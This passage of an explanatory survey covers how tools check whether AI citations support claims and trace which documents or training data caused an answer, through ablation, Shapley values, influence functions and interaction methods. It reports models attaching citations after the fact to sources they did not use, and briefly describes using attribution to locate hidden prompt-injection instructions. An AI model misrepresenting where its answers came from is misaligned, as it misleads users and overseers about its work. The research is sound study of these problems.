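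Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the threshold. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations, and a developer wants to catch at least 90% of such cases. The developer runs the checker on all 99, sorts its scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. The tool then flags every citation with that score or a lower one. A new unsupported citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, however poor the checker is, though a poor one raises more false alarms. The guarantee requires new unsupported citations to resemble the labelled ones and fails if they are subtler, so a developer who moves to a new subject needs new labels.

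A model can agree with people much more closely on a narrow task. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal research reports, a model judged whether each citation existed, matched its source and applied to the point at issue. Its labels agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A checker can also rank products well and still be unreliable on a single answer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared a benchmark that uses a model as judge with human experts' preferences. They concluded that such comparisons are suited to ranking whole systems, but that trusting one measure, such as citation support, requires experts to label that measure directly.

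### Claims that are hard to check

Even people find it hard to check figures computed from several documents. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, where the source lists 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three films. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Accepting the 20% figure requires similar assumptions, such as that A and B use the same accounting year and count the same parts of the business. The tool also has to consider A and B together.

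The simplest scores have only two values, so they can't represent partial support. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's precision score overlooks it. If the model cited A, B and a fourth source containing only "revenue rose in 2025", that source would count as irrelevant, like D, although it supports part of the sentence.

Recall and precision scores can hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the model cites A, B and C for the 20%, but C, a press release, gives a different growth rate. If the judge finds that the joined passages still support the sentence, C counts as irrelevant and precision is 67%, the same as with D. If the judge rejects the sentence because of the contradiction, recall and precision are both 0, as they would be for an invented figure.

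A paraphrase can also change a qualifier. If document B gave "preliminary revenue of $48 million" and the model dropped "preliminary", the number, the year and the firm would all still match. A lenient checker accepts the sentence because the facts are consistent, while a strict one rejects it but may also reject many harmless rewordings.

### Citation errors in research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web-search agent and 130 research questions. Software then opened every page cited in the models' reports and tested whether the link worked. A model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

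For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check on facts, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share that passed the check on facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Their method may exaggerate the fall, though. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a report with sparse citations loses marks for sentences that the citation may not have been intended to support. The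 judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 judgements.

The researchers had configured these agents themselves, and commercial products may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a harder test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because the studies used different checkers and questions, the gap between 94% and 65% can't be attributed to the products alone.

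In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where citation errors begin in three leading open-source research systems. In these systems, several agents search, take notes and pass material to an *orchestrator*, which assembles the final report. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers took the source documents from each system's log instead of downloading them again, which avoids the problem of pages changing after the run.

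To trace an error, their tool compares a sentence in the report with what the orchestrator received. If the sentence is faithful to that material and carries the right citations, the tool moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the test, until it finds the error or reaches an original document. It sorts errors into four types:

- the agent's input doesn't support the sentence
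- the sentence relies on input that had no citation
- the sentence has no citation of its own
- the sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it relies on

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and most of those were citation problems rather than invented content. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, mostly erred by citing sources for precise statistics they didn't contain. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. Agents that condensed one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of sentences or extracts, while AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once had errors in 62% of sentences.

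The researchers then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and recall on a larger set of 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance. The tool's verdicts are also uncertain. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as people 76% of the time.

### Citations attached after the fact

Even a perfect support checker can't show that the model used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*. Some products do this by design, writing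 the answer first and then searching for sources to attach.

Wallat and colleagues tested for it in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and ran the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites the altered document may just be matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

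The 57% is the rate at which one model cited planted text in documents chosen to be tempting to cite. The paper's abstract goes further than the experiment by presenting it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. The experiment doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized, but it does show that the model sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words.

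In the revenue example, a checker that can do the arithmetic will accept A and B as support for the 20% figure even if the figure came from the model's training data. Determining whether the model calculated the figure from A and B or reproduced it from training requires a causal test, such as ablation.

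## How can a tool find which text caused an answer?

The direct test of whether a text caused an answer is to remove the text and see whether the answer changes. This test, called ablation, is practical for documents in the context window but rarely for training data.

### Removing one source at a time

*Leave-one-out* ablation removes a single source, such as a document or a sentence, and puts it back before removing the next. The tool doesn't ask the model for a new answer each time, since a new answer could differ by chance. Instead, it feeds the original answer back to the model and records the probability that the model assigns to it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a source *s* as:

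```
score(s) = log p(answer | question, all sources)
         − log p(answer | question, all sources except s)
```

A high score means the answer becomes much less likely without the source. A score near zero means removing that source alone makes little difference. The score can also be negative. For example, removing the press release, C, which gives 25%, might make the answer "20%" more likely.

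Each measurement takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the model, so a tool needs one pass per source plus one for the full context. Four documents need five passes, but a tool that measures each sentence of a long article separately may need hundreds.

AttriBoT speeds up this calculation in three ways. It reuses the computation for all the text before the removed source, which saves about half the work. It tests whole paragraphs first, then sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also run the tests on a smaller model from the same family. Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. On a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. But a tool that uses the smaller model measures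 what would have influenced that model, and a high average correlation doesn't guarantee the right result for one disputed sentence.

### Removing many sources at random

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, deletes many sources at once and works out each one's effect from the pattern of results:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
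2. Toss a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it or delete it. The result is a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source deleted.
3. Give the model the question and the remaining sources, and record the probability *p* of the original answer.
4. Convert *p* to *log-odds*, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 98.5% is about 4.2, and 0.7% is about −5. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so they suit a formula that adds up separate effects.
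5. Repeat with new masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 were usually enough.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the mask, and use its weights as the scores.

For sources 1 to *d*, with *v* for the mask and *w* for the weights, the linear model is:

```
predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

The constant *b* is the prediction when no sources remain. If the weight for document B is 6, the linear model predicts that including B raises the log-odds by 6, whatever else is in the context. ContextCite chooses *b* and the weights with LASSO, a standard statistical method that minimises this quantity over *n* masks:

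```
(1/2n) × sum of (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)²
       + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)
```

The first line penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Setting most weights to zero makes sense if an answer depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true. It is also why 32 masks can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99 passes. The number of masks required grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only very slowly with the total number of sources.

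Attributing an answer this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it. The passes can run in parallel, and once they finish, the user can ask about any other phrase in the same answer with little extra compute.

Because the weights are predictions, researchers can test them. The *top-k drop* measures how far the answer's log-probability falls when the tool removes the *k* highest-scoring sources. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests the weights on new random masks. For each mask, the tool adds up the weights of the sources that the mask keeps. It then ranks the masks by this total and compares that order with their order by the answer's actual probability. An LDS of 1 means the two orders match exactly. In tests of two small models from 2024 on three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods based on attention, gradients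 or similarity of meaning.

One use of ContextCite is finding prompt injections. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time, although their handwritten test set had only 20 cases. In one apparent failure, a model refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real reason.

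Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. If a tool removes a sentence that introduces Charlie, "he" in the next sentence may refer to someone else. A tool that scores one phrase also leaves the earlier part of the answer in place, which can hide the phrase's source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so the tool may find no source for it. The same could happen with "Revenue grew 20% in 2025, to $48 million." If the tool deletes document B, the model can still multiply the $40 million in A by 1.2, because the 20% is already written. B could then get a low score for the $48 million even though it states the figure.

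### When two sources contain the same fact

Suppose the user asks only for the 2025 revenue, the model answers "$48 million", and retrieval has returned B twice. Call the second copy B2. The tool measures the log-odds of the answer with each combination:

| Copies in the context | Log-odds of "$48 million" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.7% |
| B alone or B2 alone | 4 | 98.2% |
| Both | 4.2 | 98.5% |

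Without either copy, the model almost never gives this answer. But leave-one-out gives each copy a score of only 4.2 − 4 = 0.2, because the other copy is still there. An investigator who relied on these scores would conclude that neither copy mattered.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this by considering every order in which someone could add the sources to an empty context. In each order, a source gets credit for the change that occurs when it is added, and its Shapley value is the average of those credits. There are two orders here:

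- If B comes first, it raises the log-odds from −5 to 4, a change of 9. B2 then raises them from 4 to 4.2, a change of 0.2.
- If B2 comes first, it gets the 9 and B gets the 0.2.

Each copy's Shapley value is therefore (9 + 0.2) / 2 = 4.6. The two values add up to 9.2, the whole difference between having both documents and having neither, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.4. The choice of method matters when payments depend on the scores. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers the same problem in training data, where leave-one-out could award no royalty to either of two copyright owners who hold nearly identical material.

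Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the tool has to measure every combination of sources. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the method to retrieved documents and notes that it is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Sampling reduces the computation, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified influential sources better than a common way of estimating Shapley values, especially with few masks.

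ContextCite handles two copies better than leave-one-out does. If its linear model is fitted to the four combinations above, ignoring the small effect of the penalty, each copy gets a weight of 4.6, the same as its Shapley value. But the model's predictions are poor. It predicts log-odds of −2.8 with neither copy, 1.8 with one and 6.4 with both, which implies that deleting one of the two copies would lower the log-odds by 4.6. Deleting one actually lowers them by 0.2. An LDS test on these combinations would miss this error and give a perfect score of 1, because the predicted order is correct. Someone checking the tool should therefore compare the predicted and actual values as well as their order.

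More copies make the scores smaller. Suppose, to simplify, that the log-odds are −5 with no copy and 4 with any number of copies. Each copy then gets:

| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit to random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

If the text contains ten copies of a fact, a random mask almost always leaves at least one in place, so the tool rarely tests what the model would answer without that fact. The tool can therefore show no source for a figure that every retrieved page repeats.

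Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long illustrated documents in which earlier researchers had marked the evidence. In 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document. This was true of 14 out of 26 questions about financial reports, because such reports repeat the same number in several statements. A language model searched for the copies, and two people who checked a sample of its work found that it had missed some, so the real rates are probably higher.

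Yuan and colleagues then masked the evidence and tested whether four models still answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions where the document contained a copy of the evidence. It still answered 94% of them correctly when the researchers masked only the marked location, and 53% when they masked every known copy. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was masked but not when every known copy was. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. The answers that stayed correct in both tests may have come from copies the researchers missed, the model's own knowledge or a good guess.

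The practical remedy is to find the copies first and remove them as a group. In the revenue example, removing B and B2 together lowers the log-odds by 9.2, which shows that the answer depended on what they contain. When Yuan and colleagues used software to find the copies, it recovered 78% of the difference between masking one location and masking them all. But removing the group doesn't show which copy the model used, and if B and B2 contain the same sentence, no pattern of deletions can. The 4.6 that each receives divides the credit fairly but doesn't show that the model used both equally.

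Agents copy information from documents as they work. An agent that opens document B may write "2025 revenue: $48 million" in its notes, and the figure then stays in the context window even if a tool deletes B. To test B, the tool has to remove the note too, or rerun the agent from before it opened B. Teams of agents have the same problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that leave-one-out fails when each agent has an identical clone, because the clone can do the missing agent's work.

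### When the model already knows the answer

A fact in a document may also be stored in the model's parameters, where a tool can't delete it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can therefore give a low score to a document that supports the answer.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how much a model's existing knowledge changes attribution results. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to rank passages in the same contexts before and after training a model further on texts that contained the relevant knowledge. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rankings before and after overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages related to the model's additional training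 and three from material it had not seen. They concluded that none of the four methods produced scores that reliably distinguished the two kinds of passage.

Trinh and colleagues treat a change in the ranking as a fault in the method. That is right if the user wants to know which passages contain useful evidence, but too harsh if the user wants to know which ones changed the answer, since a model that already knows a fact may not need the passage. A low score has at least three possible explanations: the passage is irrelevant, another passage repeats it, or the model already knew the fact.

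Running the model without any documents helps to show whether an answer came from the documents or from memory. In the example with B2, the log-odds fall to −5 when both copies are removed, so the model was unlikely to produce the figure from memory. If the log-odds had stayed at 4, the model could have answered from memory, although it might still have used the documents when it had them.

### Cheaper methods, and what they give up

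All of these tests run the model many times. Several other methods try to get similar scores from what the model computes while it writes the answer.

One option is to use *attention*. When a language model produces a token, each of its many *attention heads* assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and those weights control how much information the head takes from each one. A tool can average the weights over all the heads to estimate which text the model used. This works well for some models and badly for others, since many heads give high weights to words that have nothing to do with the answer.

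AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns which heads to rely on. It gives each head *h* a coefficient θ, and scores a source by adding up the attention it receives:

```
score(s) = sum over all heads h of:
           θ_h × (attention from the answer to s in head h)
```

AT2 finds its coefficients by applying 32 random masks to each of 2,000 training examples and choosing the values that best predict the effects of the masks. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, roughly what ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2's scores were about as good as those from methods that run many ablations on every answer, and the method could also trace an answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought.

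AT2 predicts the effect of removing a source without removing it, so it can be wrong about an unusual answer. A user who needs to be sure about one sentence still needs to run the ablation. Because AT2 learns from random masks and adds up separate scores, it also has no obvious way to avoid the problem of repeated facts.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) traces an answer with a single attention head that focuses on the answer's location in the context. This suits answers the model copies from a document, but it would not help with the 20%, which appears in none of the four documents.

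Another approach uses *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LoDIT, which labels each document with an unusual token such as "AA" or "BB". As the model writes each token of its answer, LoDIT checks the logits for those labels, although the model never writes the labels themselves. If a document's label has a logit above 3 for more than 75% of the tokens in a sentence, LoDIT cites that document.

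An ordinary model's logits don't give reliable citations in this way, so the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 answers with known citations. They set a target logit of 4 for the label of each document the answer cites and 2 for the label of each document that is in the context but not cited. Attribution then takes little extra compute because it happens while the model writes.

LoDIT has more limitations than AT2. It requires changing the model, so an investigator can't use it on an answer an unmodified model has already written. It also learns from citations, which show which documents support a sentence, and its main evaluation measures that same support. On one benchmark it scored 82.7 for citation quality, compared with 52.9 for a method that measures how the model's predictions change without the documents. That result doesn't show that LoDIT is better at finding causes,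 because a causal method would lose points for correctly identifying a document that misled the model. Albarede and colleagues say LoDIT's scores capture causal influence, but testing that claim would require removing the cited documents and measuring the effect.

*MaxShapley* (2025) also measures support instead of cause. It is designed to share credit among the publishers whose pages a search engine uses. A model scores how well each source supports each key point in the answer, and the method calculates exact Shapley values from those scores, without ablation. It would divide the credit for "$48 million" equally between B and B2, which seems fair for payment, but it would do so even if the answering model had ignored both and answered from memory.

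### Tracing an answer to training data

Nobody can retrain a large model without each of its training documents in turn. *Influence functions* estimate what the result would be. For a training text *z*, a common form of the calculation is:

```
influence(z) = (gradient for the answer)ᵀ
             × (H + λI)⁻¹
             × (gradient for z)
```

The *gradient* for a text is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the model's loss on that text would change if the parameter moved slightly. If the same parameter changes would make both the training text and the answer more likely, the two gradients point in similar directions and the influence is positive. *H*, the *Hessian*, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. Its inverse converts a training text's gradient into an estimate of how far that text moved the parameters. The λ term is a small correction that keeps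 the calculation stable.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 810 million parameters, which is small today, that is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made influence functions usable at this scale with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. This was the first use of influence functions on language models with at least 810 million parameters.

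A tool can compute the first two parts of the formula once for each answer and reuse them for every training text (*Usable XAI*, 2024). It still needs a gradient for each text, and there can be hundreds of millions of texts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) compress the gradients and store them in an index, so the tool can reuse them for later questions. They applied this to models with up to 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million short texts.

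Chang and colleagues found that the most influential training examples often don't state the fact the model produced. To produce a fact, a model has to learn more than the fact itself. For example, an article about other firms could raise the probability of "Revenue grew 20%" by teaching the model how people write about revenue. Such a text may have influenced the answer, but a reader can't use it to check the figure.

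The estimates are also hard to verify, since measuring the true effect would require retraining the model. Grosse and colleagues compared theirs with another approximation that is easier to compute. Other tests use facts whose source is known. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark in which researchers train an existing model further on a fixed set of abstracts and keep the questions that it answers correctly only after this training, so the cause of those answers should be in the set. But this further training involves far less text than a model's original training, where the same fact may appear thousands of times.

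Grosse and colleagues note two limits on their results. They studied models before the later training that turns them into assistants, so their findings concern how a response became possible, not why an assistant chose it over another. They also found that the patterns of influence changed considerably with model size, so they were not sure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind the assistant. The same caution applies to using results from 8-billion-parameter models to explain the much larger systems of 2026.

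### Finding matching text in the training data

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for long stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It searches an index of the training text that is sorted like a dictionary. Doubling the amount of text adds only about one step to a search, so the tool can cover trillions of tokens. It then ranks the matching documents by how relevant their words are to the answer.

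A match proves that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. "Revenue grew 20% in 2025" could match articles about dozens of unrelated firms. The tool would also miss the article that the model learned the fact from if that article used different words, such as "sales rose by a fifth".

Small changes to copied text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables and functions in pieces of code. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method on a 100-point measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

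Matches can also be concentrated in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements from the model OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training data, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A small share is expected for the decision because it takes only a few words, but the matches still gave little evidence of where the decision came from.

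### What an outsider cannot do

Most of these methods require access that only a model's developer has, unless the developer publishes the model. AT2 requires the attention weights, and LoDIT requires retraining the model. Influence functions require both the parameters and the training data. OLMoTrace requires the training data but not the parameters, so an outsider can't use it on a model whose developer keeps that data private.

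Someone with only paid access to a model can still run a rough ablation if they control what goes into the context window. ContextCite and leave-one-out need the probability of the original answer. If the provider doesn't supply it, the user has to delete a document, run the question repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. A few runs would reveal a large effect, such as the fall from 98.5% to 0.7% when both B and B2 are removed. Detecting the fall from 98.5% to 98.2% when only one copy is removed would take tens of thousands of runs. Even a rough ablation may be impossible with a product that does its own searching and doesn't let users remove a page.

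Other methods for closed models reconstruct how an answer could have been produced. Wan and colleagues also apply their programs of text operations to existing answers, by asking a model for a program that would reproduce the answer from the documents. This method needs no probabilities. It identified the source sentences that people had marked as relevant with a precision of 53%, compared with 10% for a simple prompt. But a program that could have produced the answer is not evidence that the original model worked that way.

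To test whether an answer came from parametric knowledge, an outsider can ask the question with no documents in the context. If the model gives the $48 million every time, it probably learned the figure in training. Without the training data, the outsider can't find out which text the model learned it from, or whether that text was reliable.

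## How can a tool tell how several pieces of information were combined?

Suppose a tool has established that documents A and B both influenced a model's answer that the growth rate was "20%". This doesn't show whether the model calculated the rate from the documents or recalled it from memory and used the documents to confirm it. The difference matters because a model that calculated the rate can do the same with other figures, including those whose growth rates it may not have memorized.

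Integration takes five main forms, and they respond differently when a tool deletes a source:

| Form | Example | Effect of deleting a source |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | "$48 million", from B | Without B, the figure becomes unlikely |
| Merging | "Revenue was $40 million in 2024 and $48 million in 2025", from A and B | Without A, only the 2024 figure becomes unlikely |
| Choosing between conflicting sources | 20%, which A and B imply, instead of the 25% in C | Without C, 20% becomes more likely |
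| Inferring something new | 20%, calculated from A and B | Without either A or B, 20% becomes unlikely |
| Adding parametric knowledge | "faster than most of its competitors", which no document states | Deleting any document makes little difference |

One number can involve several of these. If the model calculated the 20%, it inferred the figure from A and B, used it instead of the one in C, and applied a growth formula it had learned in training.

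### Deleting sources together

The table's fourth row suggests a test. *Joint ablation* measures how likely the answer is with each source alone, with both and with neither. Suppose it gives these results for the revenue question:

| Documents in the context | Log-odds of "20%" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −5 | 0.7% |
| A alone or B alone | −4 | 1.8% |
| Both | 3 | 95.3% |

Each document alone raises the log-odds by 1. If their effects simply added up, both together would give −5 + 1 + 1 = −3, a probability of 4.7%. The actual value is 3, which is 6 higher. This excess is the *interaction*:

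```
interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither
            = 3 − (−4) − (−4) + (−5)
            = 3 + 4 + 4 − 5 = 6
```

A large positive interaction means the answer needed both documents. A negative interaction means the sources overlap, so the second adds little once the model has the first. For example, the two copies of document B in the previous section have an interaction of 4.2 − 4 − 4 − 5 = −8.8.

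Scores for single sources don't show this difference. A's Shapley value is 4, the average of 1 (when A comes first) and 7 (when B is already there), and B's is also 4. Two documents that each raised the log-odds by 4, regardless of the other, would get the same scores, but their interaction would be 0.

However, the result depends on the scale. Those two independent documents would give probabilities of 0.7% with neither, 26.9% with either one alone and 95.3% with both. Their interaction is about 42 percentage points in probability but 0 in log-odds. A report that claims two sources interacted should therefore state the scale on which it measured the interaction.

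An interaction also doesn't show what the model did with the sources. A model might have learned the 20% figure in training but give a growth rate only when it has documents for both years. Deleting either document would then stop it from answering "20%", and the interaction could again be 6, even though the model didn't calculate the rate.

### When there are too many combinations

Each added source doubles the work of measuring every combination, as it does when computing exact Shapley values. Testing only small groups can still take many measurements, since a context of 98 sentences contains 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that score every group up to a chosen size stop being practical at about 20 sources, and introduces a method that can handle about 1,000.

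SPEX treats the model's score for an answer as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of sources. Let *s* be 1 if the tool keeps a source and −1 if it deletes it. The revenue example then becomes:

```
log-odds = −2.5 + 2 s_A + 2 s_B + 1.5 s_A s_B
```

Setting both values to 1 gives 3, and setting both to −1 gives −5, as in the table. The last term represents the interaction. (It is 1.5 instead of 6 because each *s* changes by 2 when the tool deletes a source, which makes the term count four times.) A long context has far too many terms to measure, but Kang and colleagues argue that nearly all of them are close to zero in practice. SPEX looks for the large ones:

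1. It chooses masks according to a mathematical code, so that each group of sources produces its own pattern of rises and falls in the results. Engineers use the same kind of code to recover a message from a noisy signal.
2. It runs the model on these masks and arranges the results into several hundred mixtures, each of which adds together the terms for many groups. Since few terms are large, many mixtures contain only one large term.
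3. It decodes the pattern to find which group that term belongs to, subtracts the term from the other mixtures and repeats the process.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the three sentences that SPEX ranked highest as a group were the ones people had marked as necessary. They also used SPEX to examine GPT-4o mini's wrong answers to an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words also appear in the classic puzzle, so the model may have been answering the version in its training data. A tool that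 scored each word separately identified the influence of "trolley" but missed the combination.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 sources and groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten by using the fact that when a group of sources has a large term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In the revenue formula, for example, A and B each have a term of 2 as well as their joint term. In tests on movie reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important.

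ProxySPEX uses this pattern by training a statistical model that needs little compute, made of many small decision trees, to predict how the language model responds to random masks. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions for new masks were roughly 15% to 25% better than those of LASSO, the method behind ContextCite. LASSO stopped improving as the researchers added masks because it adds up separate effects, and such a sum can't represent an interaction however much data it is fitted to.

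For a context of 100 sentences, the ProxySPEX experiments would use between 1,300 and 5,300 masks, compared with 32 for ContextCite. That is reasonable for one disputed answer but not for every answer a product gives. An investigator can narrow the search first. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which also finds that interactions in language models are highly sparse, notes that a small set of important inputs is often enough. With five sentences, there are only 32 combinations to test. But deleting one sentence at a time is a poor way to choose those five, because it would discard any sentence that has a duplicate.

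Sparse methods can fail on answers that depend on many sources in complicated ways. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people are slow to make sense of a long list of interactions.

### Editing a source instead of deleting it

Editing a document can distinguish between explanations that deleting it can't. Suppose an investigator changes the $40 million in document A to $32 million and asks the question again. A model that calculates the growth rate should now output 50%, because (48 − 32) / 32 = 0.50. A model that has memorized the rate should still output 20%, even if it gives growth rates only when it has documents for both years.

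An answer of exactly 50% would be strong evidence of calculation, since none of the documents contains that number. If the investigator then changes B to $44 million and leaves A at $40 million, an answer of 10% would make coincidence even less likely.

Editing the press release, C, can also show whether it affected the answer. The investigator could change its figure from 25% to 20%, so that all the documents agree. If the original answer mentioned conflicting figures and the new one doesn't, the model had taken the conflict into account. If neither the answer nor its probability changes, C probably had little influence.

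An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than one that changes as predicted. The investigator may have missed a copy of the original figure when editing, perhaps in an agent's notes. The model may also have other information about the firm's real revenue and reject the edited figure as wrong, even though it used the original in the first run.

### Having the model write down the steps

GenerationPrograms, the method in which Wan and colleagues have a model plan its answer as a program, avoids much of this detective work. GPT-4o writes a short Python program for each sentence, and the steps can contain other steps, as in this simplified example:

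```
fusion(
    compression(document A, sentence 3),
    document B, sentence 1,
    instruction = "give revenue for both years"
)
```

Software then runs the program, starting with the innermost step. Here, a language model shortens a sentence from A, and another call merges the result with a sentence from B. The finished sentence automatically cites every source sentence that went into it.

Wan and colleagues compared this with having GPT-4o write the answer and its citations in a single step. The citation scores below combine precision and recall. The answer scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer and cannot be compared between tasks.

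| Task | Citations: one go | Citations: program | Answer: one go | Answer: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (ASQA) | 62.7 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 55.4 | 94.4 | 39.4 | 32.3 |
| Summaries of several documents | 63.8 | 94.4 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Part of the gain in citations comes from the design, because a program always supplies a citation, whereas GPT-4o left between 25% and 40% of sentences without one when it wrote everything in one go. The program's answers were somewhat worse, especially on LFQA, although Wan and colleagues found a smaller drop when people or stronger models judged them. Shortening the documents beforehand recovered most of the loss on LFQA, and the citation score was still 87.7.

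Recording the inputs to a step doesn't guarantee that the model used only those inputs, because a model merging two sentences can add something it knows from training. An automatic checker found that the output followed from the inputs in 95.5% of steps on LFQA and 85.8% on ASQA. When a step failed this check, the researchers generated five new versions and kept the first that passed, which raised the shares to 97.2% and 87.7%. This took little computation, since only 4.5% of the steps on LFQA needed it and each involved a few sentences instead of the whole context.

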